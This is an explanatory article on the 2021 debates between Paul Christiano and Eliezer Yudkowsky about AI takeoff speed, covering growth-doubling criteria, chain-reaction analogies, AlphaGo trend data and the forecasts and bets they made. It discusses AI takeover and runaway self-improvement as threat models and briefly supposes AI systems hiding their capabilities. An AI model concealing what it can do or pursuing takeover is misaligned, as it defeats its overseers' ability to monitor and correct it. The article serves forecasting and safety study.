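# The 2021 takeoff-speed debates between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and how their predictions turned out

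## What was the 2021 debate over takeoff speeds about?

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to vastly greater power. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether AI will advance in many steps, each visibly affecting the economy before the next arrives, or have fairly little effect until one system suddenly transforms the world. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of chat conversations from September to November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, began publishing the logs that November.

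Both men worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at the AI company OpenAI and had recently founded the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for about two decades. Other participants included Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast of when powerful AI would arrive; Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run economics of AI; and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI describes them in its index, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", so the numbers in them may be rough. Some were typed close to midnight, and on 4 November Christiano warned that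 one batch of his forecasts would be easy to beat "because I'm not thinking" (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021).

The AI systems available during the debate were weak by later standards. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, in 2020, and Codex, a related model trained on computer code, in the summer of 2021. ChatGPT was more than a year away. In their first conversation, on 14 September, the two men disagreed about Codex (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky, who had not tried it himself, thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, given that the next-best coding assistant was useless. Christiano replied that Codex was useless too, though he granted that it was "unquestionably a radically better tech demo". A week later, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is therefore worth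 almost nothing (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021). Christiano thought the bigger problem with GPT-3 was that it was still really dumb.

### From Hanson to the chat logs

The dispute went back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Scott Alexander, who followed that debate as a blog reader, recounted it in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way industry did, over decades or centuries, with each invention helping inventors make the next. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something human-like, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. The debaters call this "foom", the explosive form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next.

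Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which machine learning has since made look unlikely. Christiano argued for gradual takeoff without relying on uploads. On 24 February 2018 he published the essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) on his blog, arguing that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that this earlier version would already transform the world.

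Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, and on the afternoon of 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky began posting objections in the chat, section by section. Christiano joined at 10:15 that night, and they talked until after midnight. Cotra joined on 20–21 September, Shulman had his own exchange with Yudkowsky on 21–22 September, and the group continued until the start of October. Christiano and Yudkowsky's last conversation in the debate ran, with long gaps, from 19 October to 27 November. Their bet on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad came out of the same argument.

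### Christiano's growth criterion

Christiano defined takeoff speed using gross world product, the world's total economic output in a year, so that people could check which kind of takeoff had happened. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if a one-year doubling or an AI takeover happens without a four-year doubling before it. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

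If output grows at a steady yearly rate *g* and doubles in *T* years, then (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. That gives:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In the September chat, Christiano put current growth at 3–4% a year, and the highest recent figure he could find was 5.5%, for 2006–07. His forecast was bold because it required the world economy to grow about six times as fast as usual for four years before even faster growth began.

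The words "complete" and "before" matter because any year in which output doubles lies inside several four-year windows in which output also doubles. If those windows counted, every takeoff would be slow. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in successive years, which multiplies it by about 2.06, and then doubles in the fifth year. That is a slow takeoff. If output instead grows by 3% in each of the first four years, for a total of about 12.6%, and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff is fast. The one-year doubling happens on the same date in both cases, but the greater growth beforehand in the slow takeoff gives people more warning.

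Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He objected to the essay's picture of his side, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On this view, the takeoff never shows up in economic statistics. Regulators and slow-moving institutions keep useful AI from raising output much until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission.

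This makes the criterion a lopsided test. A four-year doubling driven by AI would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, but ordinary growth does little to support Yudkowsky's, because Christiano also expects it until AI gets good enough to speed it up. Christiano acknowledged the problem when he proposed a bet on growth reaching 10% in some year before the end, noting that Yudkowsky could not collect "until doom".

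### What "slow" and "continuous" mean

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading. Christiano argues in one section of his essay that slower takeoff means faster progress. If weaker systems transform the world before superintelligence exists, AI has large effects sooner than it would if little changed until superintelligence arrived.

Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous, and he had a point, because the comparison depends on the date you measure from. Relative to the arrival of superintelligence, the effects come earlier in a slow takeoff. But people who expected a slow takeoff mostly also expected superintelligence to arrive later, so they were predicting that the large effects would come later too, measured from 2021. On the graph Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top after it.

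A slow takeoff doesn't have to take long. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that he had long taken the phrase to mean a takeoff that lasts longer. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp" in place of "slow" and "fast", though the new terms haven't displaced the old ones. He weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be shorter, because people would use AI to improve AI throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports the forecaster Tom Davidson's estimates for a smooth takeoff. AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Scott Alexander,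 who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

"Continuous" and "discontinuous" belong to a different measurement. Progress is continuous when it stays close to what past trends would predict, however steep the trend. A discontinuity is a jump above the trend, and AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures its size by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work people do.)

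Christiano did this calculation in the chat for AlphaZero, the program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself to play Go. He took the earlier rate of improvement to be about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero about eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and some inflation in the ratings, he settled on about ten years, which is a large discontinuity. He had first estimated five years, and to his credit he raised the figure during the debate. The estimate depends heavily on judgments about which scale to use, which trend to extend, and how much to subtract for hardware.

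AI progress could be continuous and still count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's growth criterion. Suppose the ability of AI systems rises smoothly, but regulators keep the intermediate systems off the market, or the systems hide what they can do. World output would then not reflect the progress until the end. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, and the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, because nobody had the right scale to see that the rate of progress was the same throughout.

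### Timelines and alignment

How suddenly AI takes off is a separate question from when it takes off, which people in the field call "timelines", but the two constrain each other. If the first one-year doubling of world output fell in 2030, a slow takeoff would need the four-year doubling to run from 2026 to 2029 at the latest. Christiano accepted this sort of implication. When Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell" broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano answered that it would have been wrong, at least if hell meant a Dyson sphere (a structure enclosing a star to capture its energy) and not just a feeling that things had got crazy.

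Yudkowsky's timelines were shorter than Christiano's. On 21 September Cotra attributed to Yudkowsky a probability above two-thirds of "doom by 2030", but Bensinger added a note to the logs on 25 November saying that this was a misunderstanding and that Yudkowsky had made no such prediction.

Neither man thought a gradual takeoff would necessarily be safe. Christiano said his reasons for finding alignment frightening were "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", although a fast takeoff would make preparing in advance more useful. He thought it fairly likely, "maybe 50%?", that near the end he would look at the state of alignment and think "oh no this is bad", and even then he would not be expecting a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which someone uses a crude language model to persuade voters to accept open borders and more housing, so that output does double in four years.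 He was willing to grant Christiano all of this, but wrote that even so "EVERYONE STILL DIES".

Takeoff speed changes which preparations are worth making. In a slow takeoff, Alexander explains, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments can see that something enormous is under way, but no single actor controls the result. In a fast takeoff, alignment methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first powerful system decides nearly everything.

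### The odds

Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be gradual, though readers of the logs could easily think he was. Alexander had assumed the same until he talked to Christiano, and reported in 2022 that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Being "holder of the gradualist torch" is, as Alexander says, a relative position. Christiano's estimate was also close to the common view of forecasters at the time. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the estimated chance that his criterion would come true was 69%, about four points lower than before the debate.

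Christiano had also described in the September chats how he could imagine a fast takeoff happening. If people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day became willing, he thought a hard takeoff very likely. Without such a delay, the most extreme version he found plausible had AI's output doubling once a year for several years under human researchers, then in six months once AI took over the research, then in three, with the physical economy barely affected until it was over. He called that "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". He also accepted the idea of an eventual foom. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed on 22 September, Cotra clarified that he agreed AI would at some point take only a day or so to cross a gap like the one between chimpanzee and human.

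Yudkowsky's position allowed for a wide range of takeoff speeds. On 21 September, Cotra asked both men for their odds on how long the passage from subhuman to superhuman AI would take, on a range from two hours to two years. She read Christiano as saying "no way" to two hours and Yudkowsky as saying "who knows" to the whole range. Christiano confirmed her reading of his view and said that an AI that could foom in two hours would obviously come after one that could foom in two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but doubted that the slower one would come more than two years earlier.

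## Why did Christiano expect smooth progress and Yudkowsky a sudden break?

Christiano expected years to pass between an AI that could foom in two years and one that could do it in two hours, because by then a huge industry would be improving AI in small steps. Yudkowsky thought the gap could be very short, because adding one missing ingredient might turn a system that can't keep improving itself into one whose self-improvement runs away. Most of their other arguments, about nuclear reactors, chimpanzees, aeroplanes and Go, were attempts to settle this disagreement.

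### Crowded fields

On 4 November, Christiano summarized his argument in two claims about what usually happens. He said that people crowd into any area that is worth a lot, and that where many people are making steady progress, giant jumps are rare and most of the progress comes without them. An AI that could transform the world would be worth more than almost anything else people could build, so he expected the field building it to be extremely crowded and its progress to be smooth.

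Crowding has this effect because people take the easy gains first. On 14 September Yudkowsky described an AI that only starts working after somebody tells its builders about the right training trick. Christiano said this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the leading ones, whose builders have already collected such tricks. Newcomers can still beat the leaders by a wide margin if they put in more effort than everyone before them combined. A small group can do it through luck or by being much smarter, but this gets less likely as the field grows. Christiano counted the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, as a big win by a small group and therefore as some evidence against his view. He thought it was a smaller win than earlier ones and expected later ones to be smaller still.

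The next step in Christiano's argument, from his 2018 essay, is that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, because the worse version of most things is easier to make and nearly as useful. He also made this argument in terms of funding. If someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

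Christiano's claim about crowded fields is the stronger one. It explains why jumps happen where they do, and it implies that a small team is very unlikely to beat a rich industry by a wide margin at something the industry cares about. His claim that a slightly worse AI comes first is much weaker, because it would be true in nearly every scenario, including the sudden ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that one hour before physicists had the first nuclear pile that could sustain a chain reaction, they had a pile that almost could. For the argument to work, the worse AI has to come years earlier and already be good enough to change the world.

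### The time to foom

On 21 September Christiano suggested estimating how long each successive AI system would need to foom. He thought that plotting these times would give "a nice graph", and he guessed from the current rate of progress in hardware and software that the time halves each year.

Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about thirteen halvings. At the guessed rate of one halving a year, the two-hour system would arrive about thirteen years after the two-year system, and somebody would have used the slower one long before then. Likewise, an AI that could foom in a day would come about five years after one that needed a month.

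The halving rule also implies a length for the takeoff, though Christiano didn't work it out in the chat. Suppose an AI exists that would need three years to foom. Anyone who waits a year can build one that needs eighteen months, and it will finish first, two and a half years from now. Waiting leads to an earlier finish until the time needed falls to 1/ln 2 years, or about seventeen months. After that, starting immediately is faster. So if somebody always sets the best available system running, the first foom to finish takes about a year and a half.

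Cotra asked whether even the AI systems of 2021 would foom if given enough time. Yudkowsky did not believe GPT-3 would, even if it had a billion times as long to think as the systems of thirty years later. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just keep printing web pages, but he expected GPT-5 to foom, very slowly, if asked to. Cotra then described the disagreement as one about what happens when the time to foom first becomes finite. In Yudkowsky's view it drops straight to a fairly small number, while in Christiano's it drops to a large number and keeps falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

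The guess about halving does not help settle the dispute, because it assumes most of what was in dispute: that weak systems have a finite time to foom, and that this time falls steadily. Christiano's evidence for trends of this sort came from tasks that AI could already do, such as ImageNet, an image-recognition test. OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to train a network to a fixed standard on ImageNet was halving in a little over a year. Nobody had any measurements for self-improvement.

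Christiano had a better argument about the handover from human researchers to AI. He expected AI to take over the work when it was improving AI about as fast as people were, and he saw no reason for the handover to happen only once AI was vastly faster. This is the reasoning behind his sequence of doublings taking a year, then six months, then three. If every doubling takes half as long as the last, all the doublings after the handover fit into 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. So even in Christiano's picture the final stage is short, and the years of warning come before the handover. He treated this as an extreme case because it has humans and AI working separately. He thought people and AI together would be faster than AI alone, so the speed-up would start sooner.

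### Going critical

Yudkowsky answered that in a feedback loop, a small, smooth change in the input can produce an enormous change in the output. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so a single neutron leads on average to *k*^*n* neutrons after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, that is about 0.000045 neutrons if *k* is 0.999 and about 22,000 if *k* is 1.001. A 0.2% difference in *k* therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million, and an operator can make that change by smoothly pulling out a control rod.

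Yudkowsky thought self-improvement works the same way. The process dies out if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to slightly less than one further improvement, and compounds if it leads to slightly more than one. Christiano wrote in his essay that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that in a feedback loop the gap between the two might be five days.

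Christiano didn't work through the neutron example. He called the threshold models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them. But a good reply follows from the same arithmetic. A pile also has a steady source of stray neutrons, which it multiplies even below the critical point. If the source adds one neutron per generation, the number present settles at 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

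| Multiplication factor | Neutrons present for each one the source adds per generation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | never settles; doubles about every 693 generations |

A pile just short of critical is therefore very active, and its operators can predict the critical point by plotting one divided by the neutron count, which falls to zero where *k* reaches 1.

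Suppose human researchers make the initial improvements, and AI makes *k* further improvements for each one it receives. AI then doubles the pace of research when *k* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* rises by 0.1 a year from 0.5, and each round of improvement is short, research runs at 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 times the human pace before *k* reaches 1 and progress runs away. Those years would look much like the smooth progress Christiano expected. He had said that if you had trend lines for two competing ways of doing something, you could extend them to estimate where they cross. You could likewise extend the trend in *k* to estimate when it reaches 1.

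So criticality alone doesn't favour either man, because the warning depends on how fast *k* rises. There is plenty of warning if *k* rises gradually with money and effort, but none if it jumps from nearly zero to above 1 when somebody adds one missing piece. Yudkowsky's evidence for a fast rise was that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is very short on the timescale of evolution, and he loosely translated it into a month's notice for AI researchers, or possibly an hour's. Christiano thought that an observer on evolution's timescale would have had notice too, because primate brains were growing extraordinarily fast millions of years ago and human culture was changing fast hundreds of thousands of years ago.

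### Chimpanzees, humans and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's best evidence that one missing piece can matter is the human species. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their effect on the world. Natural selection can't add very many genes in a few million years, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to produce the difference. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other apes also gave humans the ability to build nuclear power stations, which no ancestor had ever needed to do. He concluded that for some kinds of minds, a small change in design gives a huge change in ability.

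Christiano had answered this in his essay by arguing that evolution did not select for animals that were useful or good at science, and that abilities nobody is aiming for can change abruptly. Scott Alexander compared this to a company that makes brilliant products but has neglected for years to set up a sales department, an obvious omission. When it opens one, sales jump from nearly nothing to millions. AI developers constantly aim for usefulness, so Christiano expected it to rise steadily.

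This argument shows that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, but not that it will develop smoothly. Yudkowsky was right to call it an argument from ignorance. Christiano's expectation of smooth progress came instead from the claim about crowded fields.

On 21 September they also disagreed about human evolution. Christiano thought humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, or in changes of a kind already under way among primates. Extrapolating from the effect of brain size among living humans, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, or at an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, since most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage and are not scaled-down humans. He also asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, had not taken over, or why large dinosaurs had not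 done so first. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between brain cells, and that intelligence may not have benefited most animals much.

When Cotra pressed him, Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require a major new algorithm between chimpanzees and humans. He thought that about 95% of what made human brains worth enlarging should already have been present in the common ancestor, and that the big change in brain algorithms came somewhere between dinosaurs and primates. This position is reasonable, but it makes human evolution a much weaker example of a sudden break. If the machinery was in place for millions of years and brains then grew faster and faster, their evolution looks a good deal like a long, smooth acceleration.

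Yudkowsky still held that general intelligence would have its impact late. On 4 November he asked Christiano to imagine an investor who owns the cheetah business and copies any rival who gets ahead. Humans could not outrun a cheetah until they could build fast machines, so the investor would keep improving legs and tendons and ignore humans until it was almost too late. An AI with general intelligence might likewise be poor at robotics or translation for a long time, and attract little investment until it was dangerous.

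Christiano accepted most of the evolution analogy but objected to what it compares. Running faster than a cheetah corresponds to an AI working as a better robot, but he cared about when AI starts to do the work of the people who design the robots. Evolution has no equivalent of that, because no animal helped natural selection design its descendants. He thought even a mediocre AI researcher would be spectacularly valuable. Yudkowsky answered that AI replacing people at designing better robots sounded to him as though the world was about to end or had already ended. This exchange separates the two views better than the dispute about fossils does, because people could check whether weak AI was speeding up research as it happened.

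### The Wright Flyer and secrets

Yudkowsky agreed that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the aeroplane that flew in 1903, but he said those earlier machines did not fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower.

Christiano replied that the first flight hardly mattered to anyone who wanted to travel. Engineers had to make aeroplanes far better before they were useful, and that work grew into an industry. On 22 September Cotra pointed out that the two men were matching the history of flight to AI differently. For Yudkowsky, the 1903 flight corresponds to the arrival of AGI. For Christiano, it corresponds to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, so we are already living through the decades of improvement that followed the first flight. Cotra added that Christiano would expect smooth progress in measures that many people are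 trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height an aeroplane reached in 1903, since almost nobody was working on that.

Rob Bensinger objected that how bad a prototype is depends on the physics of the technology. The first aeroplane was nearly useless, the first nuclear bomb destroyed a city, and we can't learn from steamships which of them AGI will resemble. He is right, so the Wright Flyer can't establish either Yudkowsky's view or Christiano's. The example shows that a sudden first success is possible, but people had to argue separately about how much an AI's first success would do.

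Yudkowsky also thought that most investors and researchers might overlook the approach that leads to AGI. On 15 September he borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret", meaning a fact that somebody could discover but hardly anyone has. He read Christiano as assuming that no such secrets will be left by the time AGI is near, and that everyone will know which research leads there and how profitable it will be, and will have invested accordingly. In such a world, he said, factories for new vaccines would have been standing ready when Covid-19 arrived. In the real world, he thought, somebody might spend a billion dollars on computing power for the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million, while trillions went to related AI research.

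Yudkowsky also took the financial markets as evidence that investors lack foresight. In September 2021 they were reacting sharply to trouble at the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks earlier. If investors in a liquid market react late and abruptly, he saw no reason to expect better foresight from companies investing in AI. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself. Christiano's figures hardly look like an abrupt reaction, but a broad market index is a poor measure of one company's effect.

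Christiano had a more direct reason to doubt that a clever small group could pull far ahead in AI. Better methods and more hardware can substitute for each other, and he estimated that a year of progress in methods was equivalent to about a doubling of hardware. A group with a new idea would therefore still need an enormous number of chips to compete with the largest companies. He agreed, though, that he was relying on something like the assumption that world-changing AI comes out of mainstream research. The claim about crowded fields doesn't prove this assumption, because it predicts smooth progress only inside the crowded field, and Yudkowsky was worried about something just outside it.

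### Who would let weak AI change anything?

Yudkowsky argued that regulators would keep weaker AI from showing up in the economic figures. Scientists could already design a vaccine in about a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would change nothing. He expected governments, which already restrict house building and immigration, to restrict AI that builds houses too. He also thought small improvements would earn little under such restrictions. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, was no use because e-gold was already illegal, and it took something as different as Bitcoin to get round the regulators.

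Cotra replied that huge gains could come from lightly regulated industries that few customers see, such as chip design, software, manufacturing and logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its own AI chips. Christiano named solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and doubted that every country would refuse all of them.

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for housing and medicine, and it explains well why useful AI might have little effect on gross world product for a long time. It does not explain why AI would fail to speed up AI research, since a company needs no permission to use its own software. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, saying that if AI were feeding into the whole cycle of chip production without bottlenecks, that would be a bigger part of a foom than he usually imagined.

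### Was AlphaGo on trend?

Go was the recent case where both men had numbers to argue over. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional player, in 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Many people in AI remember being shocked by this.

On 21 September Christiano argued that the famous part of AlphaGo's progress was not much of a jump. He measured it in "stones", the gap in Elo rating between neighbouring amateur ranks, which DeepMind put at about 230 points. A graph from 2014, too early to have been drawn with AlphaGo in mind, showed Go programs gaining roughly one stone a year since 1980. By 2012 the best programs played at a strong amateur level. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui came about four years later and was four or five stones better, with one of those stones due to faster hardware. The other three or four stones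 in four years were on trend or slightly below it. The best humans were only another stone or two stronger.

The break from trend came afterwards, when AlphaZero gained about eight more stones. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a scale that made the past look predictable, and he wanted the comparison in plain Elo. When Christiano recalculated in Elo points, his estimate of the lead over trend rose from five years to about ten.

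Christiano thought the ten-year jump in computer Go fitted his view, even though it seems to support Yudkowsky's. Computer Go had been a tiny field until a large laboratory entered it. Zen, one of the better earlier programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer. Christiano's theory allows large jumps in this situation, but he did not expect another in an industry that had already spent trillions.

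Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo fitted his view because nobody in the field had announced a year beforehand that programs were about to beat the professionals. Many companies were spending billions on better software, but only one team of perhaps fifteen people, with a big company's hardware, was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He expected AGI to come from a similar area of research, where few people were working. He also noted that programs had passed through the human range faster in Go than in chess, and expected future systems to pass through it faster still.

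Neither man had predicted the jump in Go that he was explaining. When Yudkowsky asked whether he was on record as having expected AlphaGo to win, Christiano went to look through his old LessWrong comments, but he produced no such forecast in that conversation. He had also conceded on 14 September that predicting AlphaZero's rating would have required knowing how progress in Go depends on research spending. Yudkowsky said he could not have picked out Go in 2015 as the field where progress would jump, and he had not disagreed with forecasters who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. Christiano's account is more useful because it implies that the next jump should not happen in a crowded field. But until somebody measures how crowded a field is before a jump, any jump can be explained afterwards by claiming that the field wasn't crowded.

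### Innovation or industry?

The argument about Go rested on a disagreement about which past technologies AI would resemble. Christiano said AI would be like early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or basically anything else, and that Yudkowsky was saying it would be like nuclear weapons. Christiano thought even the atomic bomb did not come out of nowhere. The United States, which accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time, spent several years and tens of billions of dollars on the project. He called this the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI.

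Yudkowsky answered that you could as easily pick the Wright Flyer as the bomb as a precedent, and that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. They agreed to call the difference "innovation" versus "industry". Christiano thought that innovations start small and become industries before they matter much, and that deep learning was already a textbook industry. Yudkowsky expected AGI to be unlike earlier technologies, and said he would not be so much more worried about it if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

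AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, had examined 38 historical trends in technology for evidence on this and found ten events that produced large, well-supported jumps above trend. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so ten in 38 is not the rate for technology in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and estimated that about 24% of technologies have such a jump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that the starting figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, because AI has nothing in sight like the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons and people had been working on it for sixty years. Yudkowsky was also predicting a jump specifically around human level, while the 24% covers jumps anywhere on the curve.

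The events on the list matter more than the percentage. One is the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War. It fired shells more than 40 kilometres up, six times the previous record, but did little for the German war effort. This jump fits Christiano's view because armies were not competing on height. Another is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. The range of aeroplanes had been improving for years, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because the first aeroplane that could make the journey was much faster than any ship. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because a gradual improvement crossed a threshold in something people cared about. AlexNet, which people often cite as a jump, is not on the list.

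Bensinger doubted that any of this bears on AGI. He argued that the sizes of ships and bridges don't show whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist without huge amounts of computing power. Carl Shulman replied that past technologies, including those in computer science, show how lumpy the supply of useful ideas tends to be when thousands or millions of people are searching. Shulman did expect wildly accelerating progress near the end, as AI improved both software and chips. But he thought a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment was unlikely, because it would be a "separate, additional miracle".

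Shulman's reply is the best defence of using base rates, because it assumes only that finding AI methods is roughly as hard and as piecemeal as finding other methods, not that AI resembles a bridge. Yudkowsky answered by imagining somebody at the dawn of the hominids measuring how often earlier adaptations had helped an animal in many environments at once. That person would have concluded that nothing like humans was coming. This is a fair warning about base rates, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any base rate.

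### Where does a field end?

After MIRI published the November logs, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objected that predictions based on how crowded a field is depend on how you define the field. Small start-ups sometimes beat large companies in software, which is a very crowded field. A defender of Christiano could say that the start-up was alone in working on its particular problem, so its field was not crowded. The Wright brothers were nearly alone in heavier-than-air flight, but many others were working on flight if you count balloons and airships. If a small group reaches world-changing AI through some new Technology X, a defender could say afterwards that the field of Technology X had not been crowded.

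Christiano answered by measuring progress on the task people want done, whatever technology they use. He would be surprised to see a technology few people were working on rapidly overtake the best existing one at something people care about a lot, even if the task is as broad as "make money". He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. New technologies usually start out worse than the old ones and take work to catch up. In a large field, people notice them and invest well before they pull ahead, as happened with solar power, digital computers and cars. Both technologies therefore improve continuously, and there is plenty of data before the new one overtakes the old.

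This does make the theory testable, because anyone can name a valuable task in advance and check whether an outsider suddenly wins at it. The commenter's remaining objection is harder to answer. In software, an idea can quickly become a working product, and an AI might become dangerous while it is still a laboratory demonstration, long before it is the best way to make money. People could then track progress on every valuable task and still not see the danger coming. Christiano answered that AIs very good at research would come before an AI capable of taking over the world, and that research is one of the most valuable tasks there is.

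## What did each side predict, and why did they agree on so few bets?

Christiano's claim about crowded fields applies to any valuable task that somebody names in advance, so he wanted to test it by betting. He offered more than once to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably one about AI. They found only one bet, though they looked on and off from 14 September to the end of November 2021, with help from Cotra and Shulman.

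The September forecasts below come from the chat in which Yudkowsky and Christiano first looked for bets and from a longer search they made with Cotra the following week. The November forecasts come from another chat between the two men and from *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 post in which Christiano recorded what they had said about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). "Bet" means that both men gave numbers for the same event and agreed to keep score, with credit rather than money at stake. "Probability" means that one man gave a number, and "expectation" means that he said what he thought would happen without giving one.

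| Who | When | Claim | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nov 2021 | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the IMO by the end of 2025 | at least 16% | bet |
| Christiano | Nov 2021 | The same | 8% | bet |
| Christiano | Nov 2021 | AI solves the hardest problem of an IMO held in 2022–25 | 4% | probability |
| Christiano | 22 Sept | A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before world output grows steadily at 7% a year | 1/3 | probability |
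| Yudkowsky | 22 Sept | A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends | 65% on long timelines, 40% if the end comes within five years | probability |
| Christiano | 4 Nov | By 2024, live machine translation matches a good bilingual speaker typing at full speed | 50% (his median) | probability |
| Christiano | 4 Nov | Tesla has full self-driving in 2024 | 1/3 | probability |
| Christiano | comment on the published logs | Fast takeoff by his growth criterion | about 30% | probability |
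| Christiano | 15 Sept | World output grows 10% in some year before the end | "very likely" | bet proposed, never agreed |
| Yudkowsky | 14 Sept | World output stays on trend until the world ends | none | expectation |
| Christiano | 14 Sept | Codex earns under $10 million a year at first, then doubles yearly | none | expectation |
| Christiano | 14 Sept | Nvidia's shares lag those of other companies exposed to AI | none | expectation |
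| Christiano | 14 Sept | Yearly spending on AI research rises from about $10 billion to trillions before the end | none | expectation |
| Christiano | 14 Sept | AI gradually takes over AI research before the end | none | expectation |
| Christiano | 24 Sept | No more single innovations as big as the transformer | none | expectation |
| Yudkowsky | 24 Sept | More innovations that big | none | expectation |
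| Yudkowsky | 24 Sept | AGI needs at least one more big insight, not just larger models | none | expectation |

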